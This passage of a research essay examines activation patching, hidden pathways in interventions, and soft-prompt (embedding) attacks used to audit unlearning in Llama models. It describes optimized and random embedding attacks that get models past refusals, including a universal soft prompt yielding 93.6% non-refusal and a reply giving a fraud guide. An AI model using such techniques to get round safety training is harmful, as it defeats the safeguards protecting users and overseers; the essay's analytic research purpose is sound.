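Interpretability researchers often put a model into internal states that ordinary text would not produce. They overwrite some of its activations, observe how the output changes, and then have to decide whether the change is evidence of how the model works on normal inputs. The same question applies to soft prompts, but most of the evidence so far comes from changes made inside the model.

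### Overwriting activations

The basic technique is activation patching, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains with an example about landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces that component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

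Using a soft prompt is similar to activation patching, but at the input. The researcher sets some of the vectors, leaves the weights alone and observes the output. But a soft prompt comes from an optimizer, whereas a patched activation comes from a real run. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is closer to soft prompting because it uses gradient descent to find a direction in activation space, then patches only the part of the activation along that direction. The hypothesis being tested predicts an answer, and DAS searches for the direction that makes the model give it. Like a soft prompt, this direction is optimized only on the model's output.

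Even patching with values from real runs can create unnatural states. Suppose natural activations fill a disk of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disk, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes lined up with the coordinate axes. They also tested three common techniques on Llama-based models: DAS, adding the average difference between two conditions, and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximation. All three left the activations farther from the natural distribution than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

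### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect the computation that a claim is about. They call it pernicious if it produces the behavior through hidden pathways, parts of the model that stay inactive on natural inputs. One of their examples is a small circuit that reads four numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₄, and has three units:

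unit 1 = max(0, 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, *h*₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The circuit answers "A" if any unit is above zero and "B" otherwise. Its natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. Unit 3 is zero for all four.

The simplest harmless changes lie in the null space of the weights, which means the weights cancel them out. For this circuit, (2, 0, 5, −3) is one. It contributes 0.75 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0 to unit 1 and 2 − 5 + 3 = 0 to unit 3, and it does not change *h*₂. Adding it moves a state more than four times the largest distance between any two natural states, but no unit changes.

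A much smaller change can be pernicious. Researchers often add the difference between two average states to see whether it changes one answer to the other. Here, the average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0), natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0), natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
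| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus (2, 0, 5, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Adding the difference makes the circuit output A for both B states, but for one of them the output comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural state activates. For the other, it comes from unit 1, which the circuit also uses on natural A states.

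A hidden pathway can also cause problems that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the circuit with a third answer, C, which wins when a signal from the context is strong enough. For natural states, the threshold is at least 1.25. Once the added vector has activated unit 3, a signal of 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only contexts with a weak signal would see the expected answer every time and miss the change.

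Whether a divergence does harm depends on the claim. It doesn't matter which unit responds if the claim is only that adding this vector can make the circuit answer "A", but the activation of unit 3 is misleading if the claim is that the circuit normally recognizes A in this way. Similarly, if a soft prompt gets a chatbot to write a phishing email, a hidden pathway wouldn't undermine the claim that some vectors can make these weights produce the email, but it would undermine conclusions about the steps that normally lead from a request to a refusal.

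### A dispute over one direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues showed how a search for a meaningful direction can create a pathway instead of finding one the network already uses. Their simplest example is a network that turns a number *x* into the activations (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. Since *h*₁ doesn't affect the output and *h*₂ is always 0, the number normally reaches the output only through *h*₃. Suppose someone runs the network on 1 and patches in the activations for 5, but only along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. That is the answer a successful patch should give, but *h*₃ is still 1.

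Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name of the recipient, here "Mary". DAS found a direction in a feed-forward layer that earlier research had found unimportant for this task. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, although patching the whole layer didn't reduce the preference at all. They then removed the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero. This should have made little difference if the direction had carried the information the model uses, but the effect fell to 13.5%.

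They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result. Patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference by 140.7%, which reversed it. The reduction was still 127.5% after the same kind of removal, so DAS can find directions that the model uses.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think these cases reflect how networks spread information over many units. They also note that patching along the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. They conclude from the 4.2% that the search found nothing. A preference can halve without changing behavior, as when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues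 had argued that halving the preference is a large effect for one component, since several components usually share a job and three like this one would change the answer. Both points are reasonable. The direction does have an effect, but a researcher who required most answers to change would have discarded it.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the removal test rejects clearly genuine directions. In the small network, *h*₃ alone carries the number. Removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation, patching along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. But they use a vector shorter than 1, and Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1. When the vector is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because a network with a single output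 has only one direction left after the removal. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works.

Another objection from Wu and colleagues matters more for soft prompts. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may simply return the answer it was fitted to, which is the same problem as answer forcing. They propose fitting a direction to many examples and testing it on others, as researchers do with universal soft prompts.

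### Planting pathways on purpose

Testing on new examples doesn't reveal which mechanism produced the answers, and in an ordinary model nobody knows the right mechanism in advance. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit had a threshold higher than its input ever reached on the test prompts, so the unit stayed inactive and the models' answers didn't change. After each intervention, they could switch the pathways off, and if the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

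The experiments used about 1.4 million interventions on two main tasks. In one, the model chose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

Liu and Chen first asked whether distance from natural activations would identify the successes that came through the wrong mechanism. They scored each measure by its AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success is farther from natural activations than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, if two wrong-mechanism successes have distances of 2 and 5 and two genuine ones have distances of 3 and 6, the wrong-mechanism success is farther in only one of the four pairs (5 and 3), so the AUROC is 0.25.

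On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby ones scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. The wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The distances were somewhat informative when failed interventions were included, with nearest-neighbor scores of 0.53 to 0.84 for detecting decisions that depended mostly on planted pathways. But they were little help among the successes, which researchers usually draw conclusions from.

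This agrees with the results from speech vectors and embedding attacks, where an input's distance from tokens didn't indicate whether it was informative. It also weakens a natural defense of soft prompts, because even if their internal states were close to those that text produces, the answer could still come through the wrong mechanism.

### Optimizers look for shortcuts

Gradient descent often found directions that relied on the planted pathways. Liu and Chen trained DAS directions on one set of examples in the altered models and tested them on others. On the gender task, when the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successes depended mostly on those pathways. Testing on new examples therefore guards against answer forcing but may not detect a wrong mechanism, since a shortcut can work on new examples too.

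The optimizer didn't always use the shortcut. On the "is" or "are" task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 and 17% to 26% in Pythia-1.4B, but 46% to 47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen attribute the low share in GPT-2 to a strong natural signal for this task. More generally, they propose that the search uses a hidden pathway when that is easier than using the model's own mechanism.

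They then kept the search from using the direction DAS had found in the original model and the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. On the gender task, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through planted pathways. This resembles the search for a soft prompt that gets past a refusal, where safety training has made the ordinary route to the answer hard to use and the optimization rewards any other route that works. The resemblance is only partial because a soft prompt might also restore the ordinary route by suppressing the refusal.

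In GPT-2, Liu and Chen discouraged the shortcut by penalizing unnatural activity in later layers. On the gender task, this cut the share of successes that depended mostly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they also barred the search from the natural directions, nearly all of the remaining successes still used planted pathways, so the penalty steers the search toward the natural mechanism only when that mechanism is available.

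### Testing for a wrong mechanism downstream

Since distance at the point of intervention didn't work, Liu and Chen also developed a test of what happens afterwards. They recorded the range of each later feed-forward unit on natural prompts that led to the same answer. Then they repeated the intervention while holding every unit within its range, and calculated

score = (preference before holding − preference after holding) / typical natural preference

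with negative results counted as zero. "Preference" is how much the model favors the answer it gave, measured in logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Suppose an intervention makes the model favor "she" by 6, holding the units in range reduces this to 1, and the typical preference is 4. The score is (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25, so the decision depended heavily on activity outside the normal range. A harmless change in the null space scores zero, because it never reaches the later units.

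The table shows how well three measures picked out wrong-mechanism successes, as ranges of AUROC over the four models and two tasks.

| Measure | Pathway pushes single units out of range | Every unit stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Holding later units in range | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| Moving later activations toward natural ones, then holding units in range | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

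The high scores in the middle column are partly a result of the test's design, since a test that looks for out-of-range units should detect pathways that push units out of range. The last column is more informative because Liu and Chen spread the pathway over 128 units and kept each one within its normal range, so that only the combination was unnatural. Holding units in range then failed in most cases. First moving the activations toward natural ones helped with the Pythia models and with one of the two tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, but no measure worked reliably on the other task.

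This gap matters for soft prompts because a test of individual ranges could miss an input in which each feature has a normal value and only the combination is new. A vector such as (1, 1) is an input of this kind in the earlier example of a model with an untrained weight for the product of two features.

### How often it happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what could go wrong but not how often it does, so Liu and Chen ran the range test on models they hadn't altered. With standard interventions, including DAS, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task depended heavily on units outside their normal range.

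They also tried searches that excluded only the direction ordinary DAS had found and the one or four directions in which activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, these searches succeeded fairly often, but none of the 2,232 successes with one high-variance direction excluded showed signs of a hidden pathway. The model apparently carries the same information in more directions than the search excluded, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

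In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task depended heavily on out-of-range activity when the search excluded one direction, and 47 of 155 did when it excluded four. On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from interventions at the last token. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model, and because holding units in range may itself disturb later layers.

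The low rates elsewhere are good news for interpretability, but only regarding hidden pathways that push individual units out of their range. In the altered models, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual units left their range, but at most 2.6% when none did. Hidden pathways that keep every unit within its range could therefore be common without showing up in these figures.

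### Interventions closer to natural states

Researchers can also design interventions that follow natural activations from the start. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The average activations for the seven answers form a loop, with neighboring days next to each other. The researchers moved the model's activation from one day to another, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted to the loop.

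The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line, which cuts across the middle of the loop, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors. Wurgaft and colleagues measured this by adding up how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it gives on normal questions. The total for weekdays was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages), the total was on average 2.8 times lower along the curve.

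They then reversed the experiment, making it similar to soft-prompt training. They started with a natural sequence of output probabilities and used an optimizer to find activations that would produce it. These activations partly followed the natural curve, with an *R*² of 0.47 to 0.78 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. This suggests that optimizing for natural outputs can move activations toward natural internal states.

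However, the search covered only 32 directions, chosen because natural activations vary a lot along them, and the *R*² ignored differences in directions that the natural curve doesn't use. A soft prompt isn't restricted to those 32 directions. The standard conciseness prompt reproduced almost all of the effect of "Be concise." on the model's outputs, but features learned from ordinary text described the resulting internal state poorly, so natural outputs evidently don't guarantee natural states.

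In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model rates its confidence in its own answer, and checked how unnatural their interventions were. In one experiment on Gemma 3 27B, they replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other trials. These averages match no token, so the input was much like a soft prompt. The model's reported confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original layer 25 activation at only the line break after the answer recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Doing the same at the next token recovered nothing.

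The unnatural input was suitable here because the claim required only that the answer's content be missing. It also didn't push the later activation far from normal. At layer 25, the activation at the line break had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original, about as high as between ordinary trials. But this is weak evidence that the activation was normal, because activations from unrelated questions also had cosines of about 0.998 or more. Liu and Chen's results also show that a small distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

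Kumaran and colleagues report that all their interventions stayed within natural variation, but their figures show an exception. When they added a confidence vector at the stronger of their two main settings, the cosine at the line break fell to between 0.992 and 0.994, below the 0.998 cutoff for the bottom 5% of natural pairs. Equally large changes at the next token had no effect on confidence, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. These results don't rule out a hidden pathway that starts only at the line break.

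In a more convincing experiment, Kumaran and colleagues copied the activation at the line break from one trial to another. Activations from low-confidence trials lowered the reported confidence and those from high-confidence trials raised it, relative to copying from a trial with similar confidence. A hidden pathway could produce this pattern only if its effect also followed the donor trial's confidence. These interventions are also less likely to activate such a pathway by accident, since they used values from averages and real trials instead of values optimized for the result.

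### What carries over to soft prompts

Soft prompts don't have that protection. As in DAS, gradient descent keeps whatever produces the target output, so a soft prompt will probably use a hidden pathway if one is easier to use than the model's normal mechanism. Neither success on new inputs nor a small distance from natural activations would rule this out.

It is less clear whether soft prompts find such pathways more often than DAS does, because none of the DAS experiments included soft prompts. In those experiments, DAS changed a single direction at one position and layer. Even a short soft prompt contains thousands of adjustable numbers and affects every layer, which gives the optimizer more ways to reach an unusual state. But DAS can directly set an activation deep inside the model, while a soft prompt's influence has to pass through all the earlier layers, which might make some hidden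 pathways hard to reach.

A downstream test on soft prompts would be a good next step. Researchers could record each unit's range of activation while text leads a model to a given answer, then hold the units within those ranges while running the model on a soft prompt that produces the same answer. If the model still gave that answer, that would be evidence against one kind of hidden pathway. They could also add the penalty for unnatural activity to soft-prompt training and measure how much it reduces performance.

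The existing test would need changes first. It covers only feed-forward units at the last position, but a soft prompt can also act through attention, as in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics experiment. The test is also designed for a choice between two answers, not a long text. And it requires natural examples of the same output, which are hard to get for a phishing email if the model refuses every ordinary request to write one. Researchers could use a version of the model without safety training as the reference, but its normal ranges may differ from those of the model they want to understand.

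## Whether the behavior comes from the model or from the optimized input

The fact that a soft prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, which the exposure view starts from, doesn't show that the output was already in them. If someone pastes an unpublished poem into a chat window and asks for it back, the model's weights don't change either. The model uses an ability to copy that it learned in training to output a poem it got from the input. A soft prompt could supply content in the same way, but less visibly.

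The distinction matters most for audits of unlearning. Schwinn and colleagues attacked models trained to forget the Harry Potter books or a set of made-up authors, and concluded that the models retained much of that knowledge. Chen and colleagues attacked similar models and concluded that such attacks can't show that knowledge remains. They disagree mostly because they optimized for different things.

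### Optimizing an opening that leaves out the answer

Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that Microsoft said had forgotten Harry Potter. They prepared 55 questions with short answers, such as the name of Hagrid's giant spider. For each question, they also prepared an affirmative opening for the reply, without the answer in it. They then optimized vectors placed after the question to make the model begin with that opening, and the model had to supply the rest. The model gave the spider's name as "Sprinkles" without the attack, but its reply under the attack included the right name, Aragog.

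| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, asked directly | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, asked directly | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples per question | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best embedding attack | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, best universal attack on new questions | 28.6% |
| Unlearned model, attack combined with sampling | 38.2% |

The rise from 3.6% to 30.9% exaggerates what the attack added. Schwinn and colleagues counted a question as answered if the right keyword appeared at any of 100 optimization steps. The 30.9% also includes text decoded from the model's intermediate layers, and the best result from the final layer alone was 25.5%. A fairer baseline, sampling 100 replies to the plain question, did almost as well. Ordinary text prompts could therefore recover much of the supposedly deleted knowledge. The attack was more efficient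 per attempt, since 9.7% of the replies that began with the intended opening were correct, compared with 3.6% of the samples.

Counting the best of many attempts also lets in lucky guesses. If a model without the knowledge has a probability *g* of producing the keyword in one attempt, its chance of doing so at least once in *m* attempts is

1 − (1 − *g*)ᵐ

With *g* at 0.5% and 100 attempts, this is 39%. The chance of guessing a name like Aragog is much lower than 0.5%, but the chance of guessing a common first name may not be.

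Two results suggest that the answers came from the weights. The attack worked about as well on questions not used in the optimization. Its success rate also fell from 30.9% with one or five vectors to 25.5% with 20, whereas adding vectors should have helped if they had been supplying the answers. Schwinn and colleagues think the longer soft prompts overfitted the opening phrase.

Schwinn and colleagues used TOFU, a set of questions about fictional writers. They trained Llama 2 on the answers, made it unlearn 1% of them, and then optimized the input with "Sure, the answer is" as the target for every question. Word overlap with the correct answer, measured from 0 to 1, rose from 0.28 or less to between 0.49 and 0.54. It reached 0.52 on questions not used in the optimization. But overlap can also rise because a damaged model starts producing fluent sentences about a writer, whether or not they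 are true. Schwinn and colleagues didn't test a Llama 2 that had never seen the fictional writers, which would have shown how much of the increase came from fluency.

### Optimizing the answer itself

Chen and colleagues did test such a model, but with the complete answer as the target. They added vectors after each TOFU question and doubled the number of vectors, up to 16, whenever the optimization failed to produce the answer within 3,000 steps. They reasoned that successful unlearning should make an answer harder to elicit, so eliciting it should take more vectors.

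| Version of Llama 2 | Average number of vectors needed |
|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 |
| Trained on the authors, then unlearned by one of seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.509). The results for Llama 3 were similar. The test could have missed a small difference, because the number of vectors varied a lot from question to question and doubling it is a coarse way to search. But when Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps, the attack succeeded on every answer with only one or two vectors, so repeating the test with more computing power would have left even less variation to measure.

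Chen and colleagues also optimized soft prompts to produce strings of random characters, which can't have been in the training data. A single vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten vectors produced more than 400. (The paper's list of contributions gives these lengths in tokens, but the experiment used characters.) They concluded that one vector could hold more text than any answer in TOFU. Some searches failed and had to start again, up to ten times for one string.

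### Why the results are compatible

In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the answer reaches the vectors through the target. Schwinn and colleagues closed that route. An optimizer computes a soft prompt from four things:

soft prompt = optimizer(weights, question, target, random starting point)

If neither the question nor the target reveals the answer, any information about it in the soft prompt must have come from the weights. Answering correctly more often than chance is then evidence that the model knows the answers, even if the attacker optimizes a separate soft prompt for every question. The experimenter's knowledge can still affect the scoring if they search many outputs for an answer they already know.

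Chen and colleagues therefore show that answer forcing is not a valid way to audit unlearning, but their experiments don't establish their broader conclusion that soft-prompt attacks can't reliably audit it. The table shows what the two studies tested on the made-up authors.

| | Target contains the answer | Target leaves out the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model learned the facts, then unlearned them | Chen and colleagues: success | Schwinn and colleagues: partial success |
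| Model never saw the facts | Chen and colleagues: equal success | Neither study tested this |

The empty cell is the attack's success rate on a model that hadn't learned the answers, and it determines how strong the evidence from the partial success is. Suppose the attack produced 30% of the answers from a model that had learned them. A success would then multiply the odds that the information is present by 30 if the rate in the empty cell were 1%, but by only 1.5 if it were 20%. For answer forcing, the factor is about 1.

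### How much content a vector can hold

An optimized input can make a model reproduce much more text than a random string of 150 characters. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimized a single vector to make a model reproduce a given text. With one vector as its only prompt, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens, or roughly 1,200 words, with at least 99% accuracy.

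A language model can predict many words of a normal text from the words before them, so not all of this came from the vector. To separate the two sources, Kuratov and colleagues compared the model's loss on the text, added up over all tokens, with and without the vector:

information supplied by the vector = loss without it − loss with it

They also counted how many more tokens the model predicted correctly with the vector. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

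| Text | Longest text reproduced (tokens) | Extra tokens predicted correctly | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction published after the model's release | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

The last column hardly changes, so the vector seems to hold a fixed amount of information, whatever the text. Natural text can be twice as long as random text because the model supplies the predictable part. The old books were probably in the training data, but they had almost no advantage over the new stories. So how easily a soft prompt forces a text is poor evidence that the model has seen it, which agrees with the results of Chen and colleagues.

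How much text one vector can encode also depends on the model. One vector could encode 512 tokens of a book for Llama-3.2-1B but only 160 for the older Pythia-1.4B. This makes soft-prompt length harder to use as a measure of how accessible a behavior is, since a model may need fewer vectors only because it can extract more from each.

A universal soft prompt has to share this capacity among many requests. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, studied this by altering the embeddings at the start of a random text so that the model continued with a chosen sequence of random tokens. If one alteration of *a* embeddings has to produce a different continuation for each of *n* texts, then

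longest continuation ≈ *κ* × *a* / *n*

where *κ* depends on the model. For Pythia-1.4B, *κ* was about 119, so one altered embedding could determine the next 119 tokens of a single text, or about 15 tokens for each of eight texts. Fort didn't test more than eight. If the rule held for 100 texts, one embedding could determine only about one token for each. However, it applies to unrelated continuations. A shared opening such as "Sure, the answer is" takes up much less room, because the same information serves every request.

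Fort also tried replacing tokens instead of altering embeddings. In the smallest Pythia model, it took about eight replaced tokens to determine one output token, while one altered embedding determined 24. Text can therefore also force specific output, but about 200 times less of it per input position.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proves that a similar limit holds for every transformer. If the vectors can't be arbitrarily large, the number of question-answer pairs that a prompt can make the model memorize grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

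### Why new skills are harder to supply than new text

A soft prompt can store a particular phishing email word for word. Making the model write a suitable email for any recipient is different, because the output has to depend on text that wasn't available during the optimization.

For a single attention layer, Petrov and colleagues show exactly what a soft prompt can add. Let *v*ⱼ be the vector that the layer reads from token *j*, and *a*ᵢⱼ the weight that position *i* gives it. The layer's output at position *i* is the weighted average

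*t*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ₁*v*₁ + *a*ᵢ₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ᵢₙ*v*ₙ

Now put one soft prompt vector in front of the text. Let *v*ₚ be what the layer reads from it and *αᵢ* the weight it receives. The other weights all shrink by the same factor, to (1 − *αᵢ*)*a*ᵢⱼ. The new output is

*αᵢv*ₚ + (1 − *αᵢ*)(*a*ᵢ₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ᵢₙ*v*ₙ) = *αᵢv*ₚ + (1 − *αᵢ*)*t*ᵢ

With a soft prompt added, the attention layer's output is a mixture of its old output and a vector that doesn't depend on the text. For example, suppose two words have values of 3 and 9 and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which gives an output of 5. A soft prompt with a value of 20 and a weight of 0.4 changes the output to 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11. The output has more than doubled, but the first word still counts twice as much as the second. The soft prompt can't make the layer give the second word more weight than the first, even if a task requires it.

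Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers trained to process lists of digits. They used prefix-tuning, which optimizes vectors at every layer, so it can do anything a soft prompt can.

| Tasks learned in training | New target | Accuracy with a prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort upward | Sort downward | 0% |
| Sort upward, sort downward, add 1, add 2 | Any one of the four | 90% to 98% |
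| The same four | Sort upward, then add 1 | 93% |
| The same four | Replace each digit with the number of times it occurs | 1% |

Before prefix-tuning, the model trained on four tasks performed each of them about a quarter of the time, because nothing in the input indicated which one to do. A prefix could select one task or combine two familiar ones, but it couldn't teach the model to count. In a similar model, a prefix scored 0% on the counting task, while a small retraining of the weights with the same number of adjustable parameters reached 92%. Having too few parameters therefore can't fully explain the prefix's failure.

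These results support the exposure view for familiar skills and combinations of them. But the derivation covers only one layer, and attention can change in later ones. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of large language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. The prefixes still performed badly, so the paper does not attribute this to an inability to change attention.

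The derivation also doesn't cover soft prompts placed after the text, the position used in both unlearning studies. A vector there can draw information from the question, and the attacker can choose which words it weights most. Whether this makes it easier to add new skills is an open question.

### How prompting can be universal anyway

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) later proved, in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, that there are weights with which a frozen transformer can approximate any continuous function from one sequence to another, given the right prefix. This sounds like the opposite of the earlier result. According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a survey, one attention head is enough, and the number of layers needed grows in proportion to sequence length.

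The two results are compatible because the later one is that *some* model can compute every such function with the right prefix, while the earlier one is that a *given* model may be unable to compute some functions with any prefix. In the universal model, the weights act like a general-purpose machine and the prefix like its program, so the attention pattern never has to change. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such weights. Universal constructions can also be extremely inefficient. Meyer and colleagues calculate that one of them needs a prompt of more than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁴⁰ numbers to memorize two short question-answer pairs.

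Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for special weights. They proved that a soft prompt can make a single attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate any reasonably smooth function of a list of numbers. Their soft prompt is a lookup table. Each vector stores one example, an input *x*ᵢ and the function's value *y*ᵢ there, and the layer estimates the value at a new input *x* by averaging the stored values:

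estimate = (*w*₁*y*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ), with *w*ᵢ = exp(−|*x* − *x*ᵢ|² / 2*h*²)

Examples close to *x* get the most weight, and *h* sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose the soft prompt stores a value of 10 at 0 and 20 at 1, and *h* is 0.5. At 0.25, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.32, and the estimate is 12.7.

Attention can compute this average because it also weights things by exponentials. Multiplying out the exponent gives

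−|*x* − *x*ᵢ|² / 2*h*² = *x* · *x*ᵢ / *h*² − |*x*ᵢ|² / 2*h*² − |*x*|² / 2*h*²

The last term is the same for every example, so it cancels in the average. The remaining terms are a dot product with *x* plus a constant, which is the form of an attention score. With random weights, the linear equations for giving each soft prompt vector the right score and value almost surely have a solution. A further adjustment makes the input's attention weight on itself negligible.

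This is the clearest counterexample to the argument from frozen weights. The weights are random, so everything specific to the function comes from the soft prompt. This result doesn't contradict the derivation for one layer, because the text here is a single vector, so there is no attention between words to change. For longer inputs, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a small dataset that a given one-layer transformer can't memorize with any soft prompt, because two examples share a token and the outputs at that token can't be set independently.

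Soft prompts for language models probably don't work like this lookup table. The table works only if attention shifts from one stored example to another as the input changes, but Petrov and colleagues found that the prefixes they examined received nearly the same distribution of attention whatever the text was. A table also needs many vectors when inputs vary in many ways. For moderately smooth functions with *d*-dimensional inputs, Hsu and Lai's error bound for *n* vectors shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*^(−2/(2 + *d*)). Halving the bound takes about 2.8 times as many vectors if *d* is 1, but 64 times as many if *d* is 10.

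A soft prompt of a few vectors can easily supply a fixed text or a small table, but it is unlikely to supply the ability to write a good phishing email for each new recipient. If a soft prompt makes a chatbot do that, most of the skill probably comes from the model.

### Controls that separate the sources

The most informative control is a model known to lack the content but otherwise as similar as possible to the one being tested. Made-up facts are useful because researchers can compare the same model before and after it learns them. A model with random weights is a weaker control because it lacks both the facts and the ability to write sentences, but it can show what the optimizer learned from its examples. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prefix for an untrained GPT-2 barely did better than always giving the most common answer. That score was still well above chance, because the prefix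 had learned which answer was most common.

Testing a soft prompt on new questions rules out the possibility that it stores their answers, and Fort's rule suggests that optimizing it on many questions also leaves less room in it for each one. But a universal soft prompt can still supply a common answer, a format or a topic. In one example from Schwinn and colleagues, someone asks how to get away with killing a neighbor, and Llama 2 responds with a guide to committing fraud. The soft prompt may have introduced the topic of fraud, though the model could also have switched to it on its own.

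In the same study, a model given a soft prompt optimized on 130 harmful requests replied to 93.6% of the remaining requests without refusing. Any reply without a phrase such as "Sorry" counted as a success, even if it was incorrect.

Researchers can check whether a target leaks the answer by giving the question and the target to a control model that lacks the knowledge. If the control model often completes the target correctly, the wording reveals too much. Researchers should also fix the number of attempts in advance and use the same number for the control model and the model being tested, so that neither has more chances to guess correctly.

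Random changes to the input vectors provide a control because they involve no optimization and carry no target content. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026), Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues found that such changes can also alter whether a model refuses. If a model gives correct, specific information under a random change, the information must come from the weights or the question, because no optimizer could have written it into the vectors. A failure is much weaker evidence of what the model knows, since a random change may not bring out knowledge that the model has.

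## Whether weakness to embedding attacks predicts weakness to text attacks

The stress-test view assumes that models weak against embedding attacks also tend to be weak against new text attacks. Che and colleagues tested this by attacking 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in both ways. They found a moderate relationship, which was weaker when they used text attacks that most of the team had never seen.

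### Eleven attacks on 65 models

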